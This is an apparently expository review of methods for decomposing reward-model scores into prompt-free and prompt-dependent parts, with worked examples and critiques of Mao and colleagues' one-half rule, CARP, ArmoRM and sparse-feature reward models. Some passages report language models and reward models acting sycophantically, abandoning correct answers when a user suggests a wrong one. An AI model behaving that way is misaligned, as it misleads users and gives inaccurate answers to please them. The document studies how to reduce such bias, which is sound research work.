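When Mao and colleagues split the reward into its context-free and context-dependent parts, the reward gap between two responses to the same prompt becomes

gap(x) = d + e(x),

where d is the context-free gap, which is the same for every prompt, and e(x) is the context-dependent gap. Any value of d satisfies this equation, so a further rule has to fix it.

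Mao and colleagues argue against computing a response's prompt-free reward by averaging its score over prompts. In their example, response A scores 1,000,000 on 0.1% of prompts and 0 on the rest, while response B scores 0 on that 0.1% and 1 on the rest. A's average is 1,000 and B's is 0.999, although B scores higher on 99.9% of prompts. They also object that averaging combines scores from different prompts, even though the Bradley–Terry model doesn't determine each prompt's score level. These levels cancel when both responses are averaged over the same mix of prompts, as in the example. The disagreement is therefore about whether a very strong preference on a few prompts should outweigh a mild one on all the others.

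Mao and colleagues therefore work with probabilities, which can't exceed 1 however large the gap. They define four random votes between the two responses:

- W is the vote of the whole reward model, which prefers the first response with probability σ(gap(x)).
- W̃ is the model's vote without the prompt. Its probability is the average of σ(gap(x)) over the prompts that might accompany the two responses.
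- Z is the vote of the context-dependent part, with probability σ(e(x)).
- Z̃ is the vote of the context-free part, with probability σ(d).

*Mutual information* (MI) measures how much we learn about one random quantity by observing another, and it is zero when the two are independent. The split must satisfy

MI(Z, W̃) = 0 and MI(Z̃, W̃) = MI(Z̃, W).

The condition on Z means the context-dependent vote carries no information about the model's preference without the prompt. The condition on Z̃ means the context-free vote carries no more information about the model's full preference than about its preference without the prompt.

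An absurd split also satisfies both conditions. If e(x) is infinitely large and d is infinitely negative, Z always favours the first response and Z̃ always favours the second. Neither vote ever varies, so neither carries any information, and all three quantities are zero. Large finite values satisfy the conditions almost exactly and are also useless. With d = −1,000, for example, the gaps of −2 and +6 in the four-cell example give context-dependent gaps of 998 and 1,006.

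To exclude such splits, Mao and colleagues also require Z to be as uncertain as possible over the whole dataset. They prove that a split achieves this if, for every pair of responses, the context-dependent preference averages one half over prompts:

average over x of σ( gap(x) − d ) = ½.

Without the prompt, the model should favour no response overall once we subtract d. This rule serves the same purpose as the zero-mean constraints of functional ANOVA, but it uses probabilities instead of points. The left-hand side falls steadily as d rises, so only one value of d satisfies the rule.

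The one-half rule is sensible, and the theorem shows that it gives an optimal split, but other splits can satisfy the same information-theoretic conditions equally well. The mutual information depends on votes pooled over the whole dataset, so departures from one half on different pairs can cancel. Suppose a dataset has two equally common pairs, and without the prompt the model prefers the first response 70% of the time in both. A split whose context-dependent preference averages 40% for one pair and 60% for the other would also meet every requirement.

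### Finding the context-free gap

The rule has no simple formula for d, so Mao and colleagues find it by binary search. In the four-cell example, the gap in favour of sobriety is −2 for casual requests, which have weight 3/4, and +6 for bereavement messages, which have weight 1/4. The scores range from −2 to 4, so d must lie between −6 and 6. The algorithm tries the midpoint and calculates the average preference. If the average is above one half, d is too low and the algorithm keeps the upper half of the interval. Otherwise it keeps the lower half.

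| Interval for d | Midpoint | Average preference | Half to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 to 6 | 0 | 0.339 | Lower |
| −6 to 0 | −3 | 0.798 | Upper |
| −3 to 0 | −1.5 | 0.533 | Upper |
| −1.5 to 0 | −0.75 | 0.417 | Lower |

After 11 steps the interval is less than 0.01 wide, and it converges to −1.31. The context-dependent gaps are then −0.69 and +7.31. They correspond to preferences of about 1/3 and 1, whose weighted average is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2.

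With the same weights, the ordinary mean of the gaps is 0. An auditor using the mean would report that the model is neutral about sobriety, while one using Mao and colleagues' rule would report a penalty of 1.31 points. Under that rule, the size of the bereavement gap has little effect on d. If the gap were +3 instead of +6, d would only move to −1.33.

The two rules agree when the prompts are equally common, since both then give 2. When they disagree, the difference depends on the scale of the scores:

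| Gap on 3/4 of prompts | Gap on 1/4 of prompts | Ordinary mean | One-half rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | +0.6 | 0 | −0.004 |
| −2 | +6 | 0 | −1.31 |
| −4 | +12 | 0 | −3.31 |
| −20 | +60 | 0 | −19.31 |

The rule behaves like a mean when the gaps are small, because the logistic curve is almost straight there, and like a median when they are large, because the curve is almost flat at both ends. The gaps often grow as a reward model trains, so d can change even if their relative sizes don't.

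### Why the pairwise results may not add up

The table also shows a problem with reading d as a difference between two context-free scores. Suppose a sober reply's gap over a neutral one is −2 for casual requests and +6 for bereavements, and the neutral reply has the same gaps over a humorous one. The sober reply's gaps over the humorous one are then −4 and +12. With the same prompt weights throughout, the rule gives −1.31 for each of the first two comparisons and −3.31 for sober against humorous. If each reply had its own context-free score, the last value would have to be −1.31 − 1.31 = −2.62, so no set of three scores can reproduce all three results.

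Ordinary means never conflict in this way, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. The conflict matters for the theory because Mao and colleagues assume that the context-free reward is a function of the response alone. It does little harm in a dataset where each response occurs in only one pair, because one can give the second response a context-free score of 0 and the first a score of d. But where annotators have ranked three or more responses, an auditor couldn't turn the pairwise results into a consistent set of context-free scores.

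### Which prompts the average covers

The rule averages over prompts that might have produced both responses. By Bayes' rule, the weight of a prompt is proportional to

P(x) · P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x).

If a language model wrote the responses and its weights are available, developers can calculate these probabilities exactly, but the exact values may not be useful. Suppose two responses have 100 tokens each, and each token is on average 10% less probable under a different prompt. The other prompt's weight is then multiplied by 0.9²⁰⁰, which is less than a billionth. The real prompt gets nearly all the weight, d is nearly equal to the whole gap, and almost nothing counts as context-dependent. This is a slightly milder form of the problem with responses that occur with only one prompt.

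For other datasets, Mao and colleagues use an approximation that gives the real prompt a fixed weight p and each of K − 1 other sampled prompts a weight of (1 − p)/(K − 1). They note that p = 1 would classify the entire gap as context-free, which they call a pessimistic estimate.

With a fixed p above one half, the result can also depend on which prompt is the real one. Let K = 2 and p = 3/4. If the two replies come from a casual request, d is −1.31, as before. If they come from a bereavement message, the weights swap and d is +5.31. The "context-free" gap between the same two replies therefore changes sign with the context. Smaller values of p reduce this dependence but rely more on the model's scores for mismatched pairs.

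### Using the split to choose training data

Mao and colleagues change which pairs the reward model trains on at each step, leaving its architecture and loss unchanged. The algorithm calculates d for each pair it draws, with d positive when the gap favours the preferred response. It trains the model on pairs with d below a threshold and returns the others to the dataset, where they can be drawn again a limited number of times. The threshold is a moving average of the boundary between low and high values of d in recent batches.

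The reasoning is that a pair with a low or negative d is useful whichever part of its gap grows, because the model either learns more about the prompt or corrects a mistaken general preference. A pair with a high d may be ordered correctly because of something like length, and more training on it could strengthen the model's reliance on that feature.

The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can pick the better of two responses to a prompt. RRM, a competing method, adds mismatched prompt-response pairs to the training data. Mao and colleagues also use mismatched pairs, but only to calculate d.

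| Base model and training data | Ordinary training | RRM | Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, length-biased data | 50.6 | not tested | 55.8 |
| Llama 1B, data with altered prompts | 46.4 | not tested | 51.6 |
| Llama 8B, 300,000 mixed pairs | 72 | 77 | 82 |
| Mistral 7B, 300,000 mixed pairs | 66 | 70 | 75 |
| Llama 8B, SHP | 63 | 67 | 72 |

For the length-biased test, the researchers selected pairs from SHP, a public preference dataset, so that the preferred response was longer in 80% of them. In ordinary training, d rose quickly for those pairs and fell for the other 20%, as a growing bonus for length would produce. The new method drew more of its training pairs from the 20% that contradict the bias. Accuracy rose from 78.0% to 86.8% on ordinary chat and from 36.4% to 45.1% on safety, but only from 29.8% to 31.1% on the harder chat questions, well below the 50% expected from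 guessing.

The data with altered prompts nearly meet the requirements for identifying an interaction, because the same two responses appear under two prompts. For half of the SHP pairs, the researchers added a copy whose prompt also asked for a response "as long as possible" or "as short as possible". They chose the request that favoured the originally rejected response and swapped the labels. Ordinary training averaged 46.4% on the combined data, compared with 52.0% when trained on the original pairs alone. The new method averaged 51.6%, recovering nearly all of the loss.

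It's less clear that the model learned when length matters. Mao and colleagues say their method prioritized the original pairs, which were harder to learn than the copies. Some of the improvement may therefore come from training less on the copies, which are the examples that show preferences changing with the prompt. But in their plots, both the originals and the copies ended up with mostly positive context-dependent gaps, so the model hadn't simply ignored the copies.

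The gains in the larger experiments carried over to choosing responses. When reward models trained on SHP picked the best of 32 responses, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chatbot answers, was 35.8% with ordinary training, 41.1% with RRM and 44.7% with the new method.

Mao and colleagues say that the additive form of their split may not suit every reward model or dataset, and that this inaccuracy prevents them from using the context-dependent part as a score. Strictly speaking, every reward can be written in the additive form, but d may not correspond to anything separate in the model.

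They illustrate this with a simulated reward that multiplies a response's quality given the prompt (about 1 for the better response and 0.1 for the worse one) by its length relative to the average. Doubling the length of an average-length response adds about 1 point if it is good and 0.1 if it is poor, so the reward has no fixed length bonus for a split to recover. (Taking logarithms would make the two factors additive.) The algorithm still gave lower values of d to most of the pairs in which the preferred response was shorter. It would therefore have trained on roughly the right pairs, even though its estimate of the context-free part was wrong.

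### Predicting the prompt from the response

Lu and colleagues measure the connection to the prompt in the response itself, without using the reward model's scores. Their method, CARP, assumes that the embedding of a response (its numerical representation in a language model) is a sum:

embedding of y = f(intention behind the prompt) + g(artefacts).

The artefacts, such as padding and flattery, are independent of the prompt and average out to a constant. This claim is about how a network represents responses, and it could be true even if the reward had large interactions.

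If the assumption holds, several responses to one prompt share the intention and differ in their artefacts. Lu and colleagues collected 20,000 prompts with four responses each and trained a linear decoder to reconstruct the prompt's embedding from a response. The squared error of the reconstruction, s(x, y), should be low when the response clearly reflects the prompt. They then trained reward models with the loss

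−log σ( gap + k [ s(x, y_chosen) − s(x, y_rejected) ] ),

where k sets the strength of the adjustment. If the preferred response also has the lower error, the added term is negative and the network must learn a larger gap to compensate. In the ideal case, the result is the ordinary reward minus k · s(x, y). CARP therefore leaves existing context-free preferences alone and adds a penalty for responses that seem off topic, whereas Mao and colleagues try to stop context-free preferences from growing.

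The penalty has a context-free part of its own. Let x̂(y) be the prompt embedding that the decoder reconstructs from y, and let μ be the average prompt embedding. If we pair y with random prompts, its average error is

|x̂(y) − μ|² + a constant.

A vague reply that could answer almost anything will tend to have x̂(y) close to μ, so its average penalty across prompts is smaller than that of a reply that points to one unusual question, although the specific reply should have the lower error on its own prompt. This difference in average penalty shows that even a term designed to measure fit with the prompt has a main effect of the response.

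In a test on 300 responses, the decoder's error was lower for the original than for a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time. It was lower for the preferred response than for the rejected one only 48.7% of the time, about chance. Lu and colleagues take this as evidence that the error contains information that human labels don't. It also means that how well a response reflected the prompt, as the decoder measures it, was almost unrelated to which response people preferred in those pairs.

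CARP nevertheless raised the RewardBench accuracy of a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B from 83.22% to 86.83%. The table includes a smaller model and RRM, which Lu and colleagues adapted to their setup. In the first row, every pair counts equally.

| RewardBench accuracy (%) | 9B, ordinary | 9B, RRM | 9B, CARP | 2B, ordinary | 2B, RRM | 2B, CARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 83.22 | 85.93 | 86.83 | 72.46 | 75.51 | 74.54 |
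| Chat | 96.37 | 97.21 | 94.69 | 97.77 | 96.37 | 96.93 |
| Harder chat | 63.37 | 67.98 | 68.86 | 54.82 | 57.24 | 58.99 |
| Safety | 89.73 | 80.95 | 88.24 | 83.24 | 68.92 | 79.05 |
| Reasoning | 82.88 | 91.40 | 89.87 | 66.18 | 79.52 | 71.56 |

Most of the overall gain for the larger model comes from reasoning. Lu and colleagues also compared a lengthened response with a version that drifted off topic. The ordinary 9B model preferred the on-topic version 50.0% of the time, and the CARP model 64.2%.

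Safety accuracy fell for both model sizes because, according to Lu and colleagues, a good answer to a harmful request is often a refusal, which looks off topic, while a dangerous answer does exactly what the prompt asks. They therefore turn off the adjustment for any pair in which the preferred response has a much higher error than the rejected one, about 7% of the training pairs for the 9B model. With this exception, the smaller model's safety accuracy was 79.05%. It fell to 65.68% when they raised the cut-off so high that few pairs, if any, would be exempt.

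Mao and colleagues' split should treat refusals differently. Preferring a refusal to a direct answer makes sense after a request for a weapon but not after a request for a recipe, so a competent reward model's preference for the refusal would change with the prompt and count as context-dependent. This may be one reason safety accuracy rose from 67% to 81% in their 8B experiment. Both methods are meant to favour what depends on the prompt, but Mao and colleagues' method uses the change in reward when the prompt changes, while the other uses traces of the prompt in the text.

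### Other ways to decide what a reward model should ignore

Developers can also name the unwanted influences in advance. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) train a reward model to predict human choices while penalising the mutual information between its preferences and a listed attribute, such as length, formatting or sycophancy. Because the method targets only the listed attributes, it preserves a general preference for honesty unless honesty is listed, but it also leaves in place any bias that nobody thought to list.

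The penalty might also remove too much. Li and colleagues can't calculate how much information the preferences contain about the attribute, so they reduce an upper bound, the information about the attribute in the network's final internal states. A reward model needs information about length to score how well a response follows a request to be brief. A strong enough penalty could remove this useful interaction between prompt and length along with a general bonus for length.

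*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that computes a joint embedding of the prompt and response and divides it into "causal" and "non-causal" factors. The reward depends only on the causal factors. A second predictor estimates the human choice from the non-causal factors, and training changes the embedding so that this predictor fails. A decoder has to reconstruct the original embedding from both sets of factors, which discourages the network from losing information.

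This method separates factors by whether they are relevant to the reward, so a preference that holds for every prompt can still count as causal. Its weakness is that human choices define relevance. If annotators usually chose longer responses, length helps predict their choices, and the second predictor would push information about length out of the non-causal factors. Only a general penalty on how much information the causal factors carry discourages them from encoding length. Yang and colleagues report that their reward models were less sensitive to length and sycophancy, so the method can help in practice, but its objective doesn't guarantee this.

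In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) instead divide the prompt into evidence and social pressure, such as "As an expert, I believe...". They want a language model to change its answer in response to new evidence but not to pressure. They record the model's answer to each question with the evidence and no pressure. During reinforcement learning, a hand-built reward compares each answer given under pressure with this *context-matched* baseline, using a separate model that estimates whether one text supports or contradicts another. The baseline changes with the evidence, so the model can't score well by always repeating one position.

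Sycophancy fell by about 16 to 17 percentage points in all five models tested when the user suggested a wrong answer. The training data did not include this form of pressure. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 71.5% to 55.0%.

The reward is a weighted sum of five terms, and Mohsin and colleagues argue that each governs a separate aspect of behaviour. When they removed the term for resisting pressure, for example, their measure of drift under pressure rose from 0.03 to 0.15, while the other measures changed little. But the terms for factual correctness and for fidelity to the evidence have the same formula. On factual questions, only the sum of their weights affects the reward, so the scores do not reflect the distinction that the method's description draws between them.

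### Is a context-free preference a prejudice?

Mao and colleagues describe a large context-free gap as a sign of "strong prejudice", because the model favours one response regardless of the prompt. "Prejudice" is a fair description of a fixed bonus for length, but a poor one of a preference for honest answers over fabricated ones, or for answers that don't abuse the user. Such preferences come close to what Sen called basic value judgements, and a reward model that applied them only to certain prompts would usually be worse.

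Suppose a polite reply beats an insulting one by 5 points under every prompt. The one-half rule gives d = 5 and e(x) = 0, so the whole preference counts as context-free. If a developer used e(x) as the reward, the two replies would get the same score. Mao and colleagues' method would only postpone training on the pair. At a gap of 5, the Bradley–Terry loss is already below 0.01, so further training on the pair would teach the model very little. Postponing pairs is riskier early in training. The threshold depends on other pairs in recent batches, so the algorithm could postpone a pair about honesty while the model's preference for the honest answer is still weak.

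Context-dependent preferences can be just as spurious as context-free ones. In Fein and colleagues' tests, reward models often stopped preferring a correct answer when the user suggested an incorrect one. That change depends entirely on the prompt, so a method that encourages context-dependent preferences won't necessarily discourage it. Mohsin and colleagues consider it a virtue for a reward model's preferences not to depend on the prompt in this way.

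Classifying a preference as context-free means averaging over prompts, so the result depends on the reference distribution as well as the reward model. A preference against insults may hold for every customer-service question but not for requests to write a villain's dialogue. Whether a preference is spurious depends instead on what people have reason to want. Length bias is both context-free and spurious, which probably explains why it is the standard example.

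### Why better scores do not validate the split

RewardBench tests only the total reward, which is the same however a developer splits it into prompt-free and prompt-related parts, so a high score can't show that the split is right.

Mao and colleagues use a simulation with a multiplied reward to argue that their method can still improve training when the additive split is inaccurate. If so, an improvement in training is not evidence that the split is accurate. Their experiments compare the method with ordinary training and RRM, but not with a simpler rule that postpones pairs with a large total gap, although they mention that researchers have used similar rules to train language models. Without that comparison, it's hard to tell how much of the 10-point gain for the 8B model comes from separating the two parts of the reward and how much from spending less time on pairs the model already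 gets right.

Comparisons between methods also depend on the implementation. RRM raised safety accuracy from 67% to 75% in Mao and colleagues' 8B experiment, but lowered it from 89.73% to 80.95% in Lu and colleagues' 9B experiment, where it had to handle ties differently. The benchmark gains are good evidence that these methods can produce more accurate reward models. To test the split itself, researchers would have to compare the estimated values of d and e(x) with human choices between the same two responses under many prompts.

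## Additive decompositions inside the reward model

Anyone with access to a reward model's weights can divide a score into contributions from parts of the network instead of from the prompt and the response. These contributions add up to the score, and computing them requires no averaging over prompts. But additivity over network components doesn't imply additivity over prompt and response.

### Why the score is a sum over components

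In the usual architecture, each layer has two blocks. The attention block gathers information from earlier tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each token separately. Each block adds its output to a running total. At the last token, the head multiplies the final total h by a fixed list of weights w and adds a constant b:

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b.

Because h is a sum, the score is one too:

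r(x, y) = b + w · h₀ + Σₗ [ w · attnₗ(x, y) + w · mlpₗ(x, y) ],

where h₀ is the initial representation of the last token and l runs over the layers. Each term inside the brackets is the *contribution* of one block. A model with 32 layers has 64 of them. The term w · h₀ usually drops out of the reward gap, since most chat formats end every response with the same marker.

The formula omits the network's rescaling of h to a standard size just before the head. Nadaf treats this step as part of w, which simplifies the algebra but introduces a small inconsistency. Dividing every contribution by the same factor makes the sum exact again, but that factor depends on all the blocks together.

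Suppose h has two entries and the head reads the first entry. One block adds (3, 0) and another adds (0, 4), so the total is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by the length gives a score of 3/5 = 0.6, to which the second block contributes zero. But removing that block would leave a total of (3, 0), with length 3, and raise the score from 0.6 to 1.

### Interactions within a single component

Attention blocks read tokens from both the prompt and the response, and the MLPs transform a total that already mixes the two. Suppose the scores in the four-cell example came from just two blocks:

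| Cell | Attention block | MLP | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual, humorous | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Casual, sober | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Bereavement, humorous | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Bereavement, sober | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The attention block adds 3 points more to the humorous response than to the sober one for the casual request, and 3 points less for the bereavement. The MLP adds 1 point less to the humorous response for the casual request and 3 points less for the bereavement. These differences change by 6 points and 2 points between prompts, which add up to the 8-point change in the reward gap. An auditor could therefore apply functional ANOVA to each block to find where in the network the interaction arises. This requires all four cells, because the contributions to a single score don't show how any of them would change under another prompt.

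Interactions in different blocks can also cancel. If the MLP instead favoured sobriety by 5 points for the casual request and humour by 1 point for the bereavement, the total gap would be 2 points under both prompts, so the reward would be additive over prompt and response even though neither block's contribution was.

### Contributions compared with causal effects

Nadaf's library, reward-lens, calculates these contributions. Nadaf tried it on about 695 RewardBench pairs with two 32-layer models, a Llama-based Skywork model and ArmoRM. In both models, the last MLP had one of the ten largest contributions in at least 192 of the 200 pairs in each of three categories: helpfulness, safety and correctness. When Nadaf added up Skywork's contributions layer by layer, the gap between the two responses reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the network.

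Nadaf tested whether the last few layers determine the preference by running the preferred response through the network, replacing one block's output with its output for the rejected response, and recording the change in the score. Nadaf did this for each of the 64 blocks, then ranked the blocks by the size of their contributions and by the size of these changes. The table gives the correlation between the two rankings.

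| Pair tested | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

For Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs contributed the most (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points), but swapping late MLPs had almost no effect. Swapping the first MLP changed the score by 30.31 points, the second MLP by 11.53 and the first attention block by 6.09. For the correctness pair, attention blocks in the middle of the network had the largest effects, at 13 to 16 points.

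Nadaf explains this by redundancy, arguing that other paths through the network can compensate for a change to a late MLP, whereas later layers can't repair damage to an early one. The claim about early layers is plausible, since all later layers build on their output. But compensation can't explain a negligible effect for the last MLP, because only the rescaling and the head come after it. Swapping its output at the last token should change the score by roughly the difference between its contributions to the two responses.

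The way the library swaps outputs may explain more of the contrast. It matches the two texts token by token and stops at the end of the shorter one. If the preferred response is longer, its last token keeps the original output. The head reads only that token, so swapping the last MLP's output at earlier tokens doesn't change the reward. Swapping an early block's output can still affect the last token, because later attention blocks carry the change there.

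The size of the early effects is also suspicious. On helpfulness pairs, Skywork's scores for the two responses differed by 6.4 points on average, so a 30-point change probably doesn't just transfer the preference from one response to the other. Combining the tokens of one text with the first layer's output for another may produce an internal state that no real text would. Nadaf warns that swapping in general can cause this problem.

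The evidence is also limited, because swapping all 64 blocks takes about half an hour per pair and Nadaf tested only one pair for each quality. For ArmoRM's correctness pair, an ordinary correlation gives +0.42 where the rank correlation gives +0.125, so a few extreme blocks make a big difference. The results are a good reason not to read a contribution as a cause, but the averages of −0.256 and −0.027 are weak evidence of what other pairs would show. Because both responses in a swap answer the same prompt, the experiment also doesn't measure the interaction between prompt and response, which would require swapping outputs between prompts.

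### ArmoRM's prompt-dependent weights

ArmoRM's score is also a sum over named qualities. Wang and colleagues trained a linear layer to predict 19 ratings from eight datasets, including helpfulness, truthfulness, verbosity, safety and the readability of code. They then froze that layer and trained a small network, the *gate*, to choose weights that make the total agree with preference data. The reward is

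R(x, y) = Σₖ gₖ(x) [ sₖ(x, y) − λₖ s_verbosity(x, y) ],

where sₖ is the k-th score and gₖ(x) is its weight for that prompt. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The term with λₖ is a penalty for verbosity, which Wang and colleagues added because most of the scores were highly correlated with it. They chose each λₖ so that the adjusted score had no rank correlation with verbosity on one large dataset, UltraFeedback. This is another average over a reference distribution. A preference for long answers to some prompts and short answers to others could cancel out in it.

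Since g depends on the prompt, the reward would contain an interaction even if all 19 scores ignored the prompt. The four-cell table can be built this way from two invented scores and no verbosity penalty:

| | Humorous reply | Sober reply |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 7 | 1 |
| Tact | −5 | 5 |

For the casual request, the gate gives entertainment a weight of 3/4 and tact a weight of 1/4. The humorous reply scores 3/4 × 7 + 1/4 × (−5) = 4, and the sober one scores 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 5 = 2. For the bereavement, the weights are reversed, so the humorous reply scores −2 and the sober one scores 4.

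An auditor who replaced the gate with its average weights, 1/2 and 1/2, would compute a score of 1 for the humorous reply and 3 for the sober one under both prompts. The reported gap would be 2, but the real gaps are −2 and +6. If three quarters of the prompts were casual, the average weights would be 5/8 and 3/8, and the reported gap would be 0.

Nadaf's library makes a cruder approximation for ArmoRM, giving each of the 19 scores an equal weight of 1/19, or about 0.053. Nadaf acknowledges that no single set of weights is right for every prompt, but considers the mean good enough for aggregate analyses. The model card, RLHFlow's *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model*, shows how different the real weights can be. For a prompt that asks for synonyms of "beautiful", it lists the three largest coefficients after the verbosity penalty:

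| Score | ArmoRM's coefficient | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Code complexity | +0.199 | +0.053 |
| Verbosity | −0.109 | +0.053 |
| Instruction following | +0.079 | +0.053 |

If a response's verbosity score rose by 0.5 and the other 18 scores stayed the same, ArmoRM's reward for this prompt would fall by about 0.054, but with equal weights it would appear to rise by 0.026. Nadaf reports average gaps of only 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM, so errors of this size could easily reverse a conclusion. Nadaf's contributions and swap effects for ArmoRM describe the plain average of its 19 scores, which can differ a good deal from its actual reward.

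### Sparse features

Named ratings are expensive to collect. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) look for the parts of the reward without using such ratings. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to rewrite another network's internal state as a combination of a few *features* from a very large set. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept.

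Their reward model, SARM, uses the first half of a Llama model. An autoencoder converts the state at the last token into features, and a linear head adds them up:

r(x, y) = Σᵢ wᵢ zᵢ(x, y),

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and wᵢ is its weight. In the version based on a model with 3 billion parameters, at most 144 of about 49,000 features are active for any text, so the list behind each score is fairly short. The weights are the same for every prompt, unlike ArmoRM's. But each zᵢ depends on the prompt and response together, and a feature could respond specifically to jokes about a death.

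The labels come from GPT-4o, which reads texts that activate a feature and describes what they have in common. Its instructions, which are in the extended version of the paper, also ask for a score from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (a clear pattern with no exceptions). The score tests whether the label fits the texts GPT-4o used to write it. A stricter test would use the label to predict which new texts activate the feature.

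Some of the published examples don't fit their labels well. One of the three texts for "Ethical considerations" is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." The feature for "Derogatory and offensive" content also responds to advice on living frugally under an alias. A sentence about reusable code illustrates both "Calculations and programming" and "General advice". The extended version acknowledges that the training doesn't guarantee that features match human concepts.

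Zhang and colleagues also intervened on the feature most strongly associated with safe responses in one benchmark. They multiplied its weight by a constant and rescored the responses in another benchmark. Rewards rose for the preferred responses to safety prompts and hardly changed for the other responses.

Multiplying wᵢ by c changes the reward by (c − 1)wᵢzᵢ, so the reward was certain to change wherever the feature was active. The experiment adds evidence about where the feature is active. This evidence supports a connection with safety, but a feature that detects polite refusals might also pass this test. The comparison group also mixes rejected responses to safety prompts with responses to all other prompts, which could hide a change in the rewards of the rejected responses.

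*SteerRM* (2026) describes a more demanding check of whether certain features represent formatting. If they do, suppressing them should help most when the worse response has the more elaborate formatting, as in the hard part of the benchmark RM-Bench. In a Gemma-based reward model, suppressing them raised accuracy on the hard part from 39.1% to 44.8% and left accuracy on the normal part essentially unchanged. This fits the prediction, although the model still chose the wrong response in most of the hard comparisons.

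### Principal components of preference data

*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides a reward into parts without training a new network. For each preference pair, the method subtracts an existing network's representation of the rejected response from its representation of the preferred one. Principal component analysis then finds the perpendicular directions along which these differences vary most. Each direction serves as a reward head, and a weighted sum of the heads forms a *Decomposed Reward Model*.

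The method makes little use of the annotators' choices. If z is the difference for one pair, the analysis depends on the products zzᵀ, and swapping the preferred and rejected responses leaves these unchanged because (−z)(−z)ᵀ = zzᵀ. The choices affect the result only through an initial step that subtracts the average difference. A component therefore shows how two responses to a prompt tend to differ, but determining which direction along it people prefer requires further labels. Luo and colleagues note that the sign of each component is arbitrary.

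To find out what the heads represent, they tested the first 100 on small sets of comparisons about single qualities, from Pitis and colleagues' dataset. One head, based on a Gemma reward model, chose correctly in 96.4% of comparisons about humour, compared with 69.0% for an ordinary reward head. If 100 heads guessed at random on a set of just over 80 comparisons, the best would get about 64%, so luck alone can't explain the result. But "the humour head" would be too narrow a name, because the same head was also one of the two best for user-friendliness. Another head was best for both storytelling and linguistic creativity.

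For each quality, Luo and colleagues then weighted the 100 heads by how well they fitted five labelled comparisons. They did the same with 100 random directions. The table gives accuracy for the Gemma-based model.

| Heads | Humour | User-friendliness | All five qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trained head | 69.0% | 50.6% | 71.4% |
| 100 random heads | 90.7% | 71.3% | 84.8% |
| 100 principal components | 97.5% | 78.9% | 90.0% |

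Random directions, which have no intended meaning, gave nearly three quarters of the overall improvement. For a Llama-based model, the better of two kinds of random head gave 3.1 points of an 8.7-point improvement. Principal components are useful for adapting a reward to a new user, but parts that aren't interpretable can provide most of that benefit. Luo and colleagues say they did not examine each head by hand to identify its meaning.

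### Testing whether the names fit

The names of ArmoRM's scores come from the datasets that supplied the ratings. Wang and colleagues kept similar ratings separate because different judges produced them. The helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer came from about 200 people in the United States, while those in UltraFeedback came from GPT-4. ArmoRM therefore has two helpfulness scores, which may not measure the same thing.

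Each response in the training data also had ratings from only some of the datasets. The layer learned to predict code complexity from answers to programming questions, so its score for a list of synonyms is an extrapolation. The gate nevertheless gave that score the largest coefficient for the synonyms prompt. Training rewards the gate for predicting preferences, not for using scores as their names suggest, so the gate will use the "code complexity" score on ordinary prose if it happens to track something useful there.

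The model card compares ArmoRM's predictions with human ratings for one response to that prompt. On a scale from 0 to 4, people gave the response 3 for helpfulness (ArmoRM predicted 2.78), 3 for correctness (2.86), 4 for coherence (3.48), 2 for complexity (1.38) and 2 for verbosity (1.30). The predictions are reasonable, but a single example can't show whether the five scores measure different things.

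Scores with different names may all rise with general quality. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) builds this into its theory by assuming that the combined attribute scores correlate positively with overall preference. It also treats the scores as linear functions of one shared internal representation. Predicting preferences well is therefore weak evidence that a score measures the attribute it is named after. *ENCORE* (2025) reports that safety scores predict preferences less well when their ratings have high entropy (are spread widely over the scale), and it gives such scores less weight. This is a sensible way to improve accuracy, but it doesn't test whether each score measures its named attribute.

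A better test is whether opposite directions have opposite effects on the score. Nadaf used contrasting texts to find directions for "confidence" and "hedging" inside the Skywork model. Adding the confidence direction to the model's internal state raised the score by 0.77 points per unit, and adding the hedging direction raised it by 0.71. The two directions probably share something that their names don't describe. When Nadaf directly compared confident and hedged versions of the same content, Skywork scored the confident ones lower, although there were only two pairs.

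In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested named scores most directly. Their reward model has separate heads for accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to the context and tone. They damaged responses one quality at a time, and report that each head's score fell most when the damage targeted its own quality. This is much better evidence than accuracy on a benchmark, because five copies of a general quality score would fail this test. A head could still pass while responding considerably to other kinds of damage.

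Each head also correlated most strongly with the matching ratings from two language models, GPT-6.1-Sol and DeepSeek-4.1-flash. The same two models had supplied the training ratings, so the correlations show that the heads learned to reproduce those models' ratings. If both models overrate the accuracy of responses that sound confident, the accuracy head will probably do so too, and the correlation will still be high.

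Multi-Head ProbeRM averages the five scores to get the final reward, so each score has a weight of one fifth for every prompt. This avoids the problem with ArmoRM's changing weights, but any interaction between prompt and response remains inside the scores. For example, a compliance score has to depend on what the prompt asked for.
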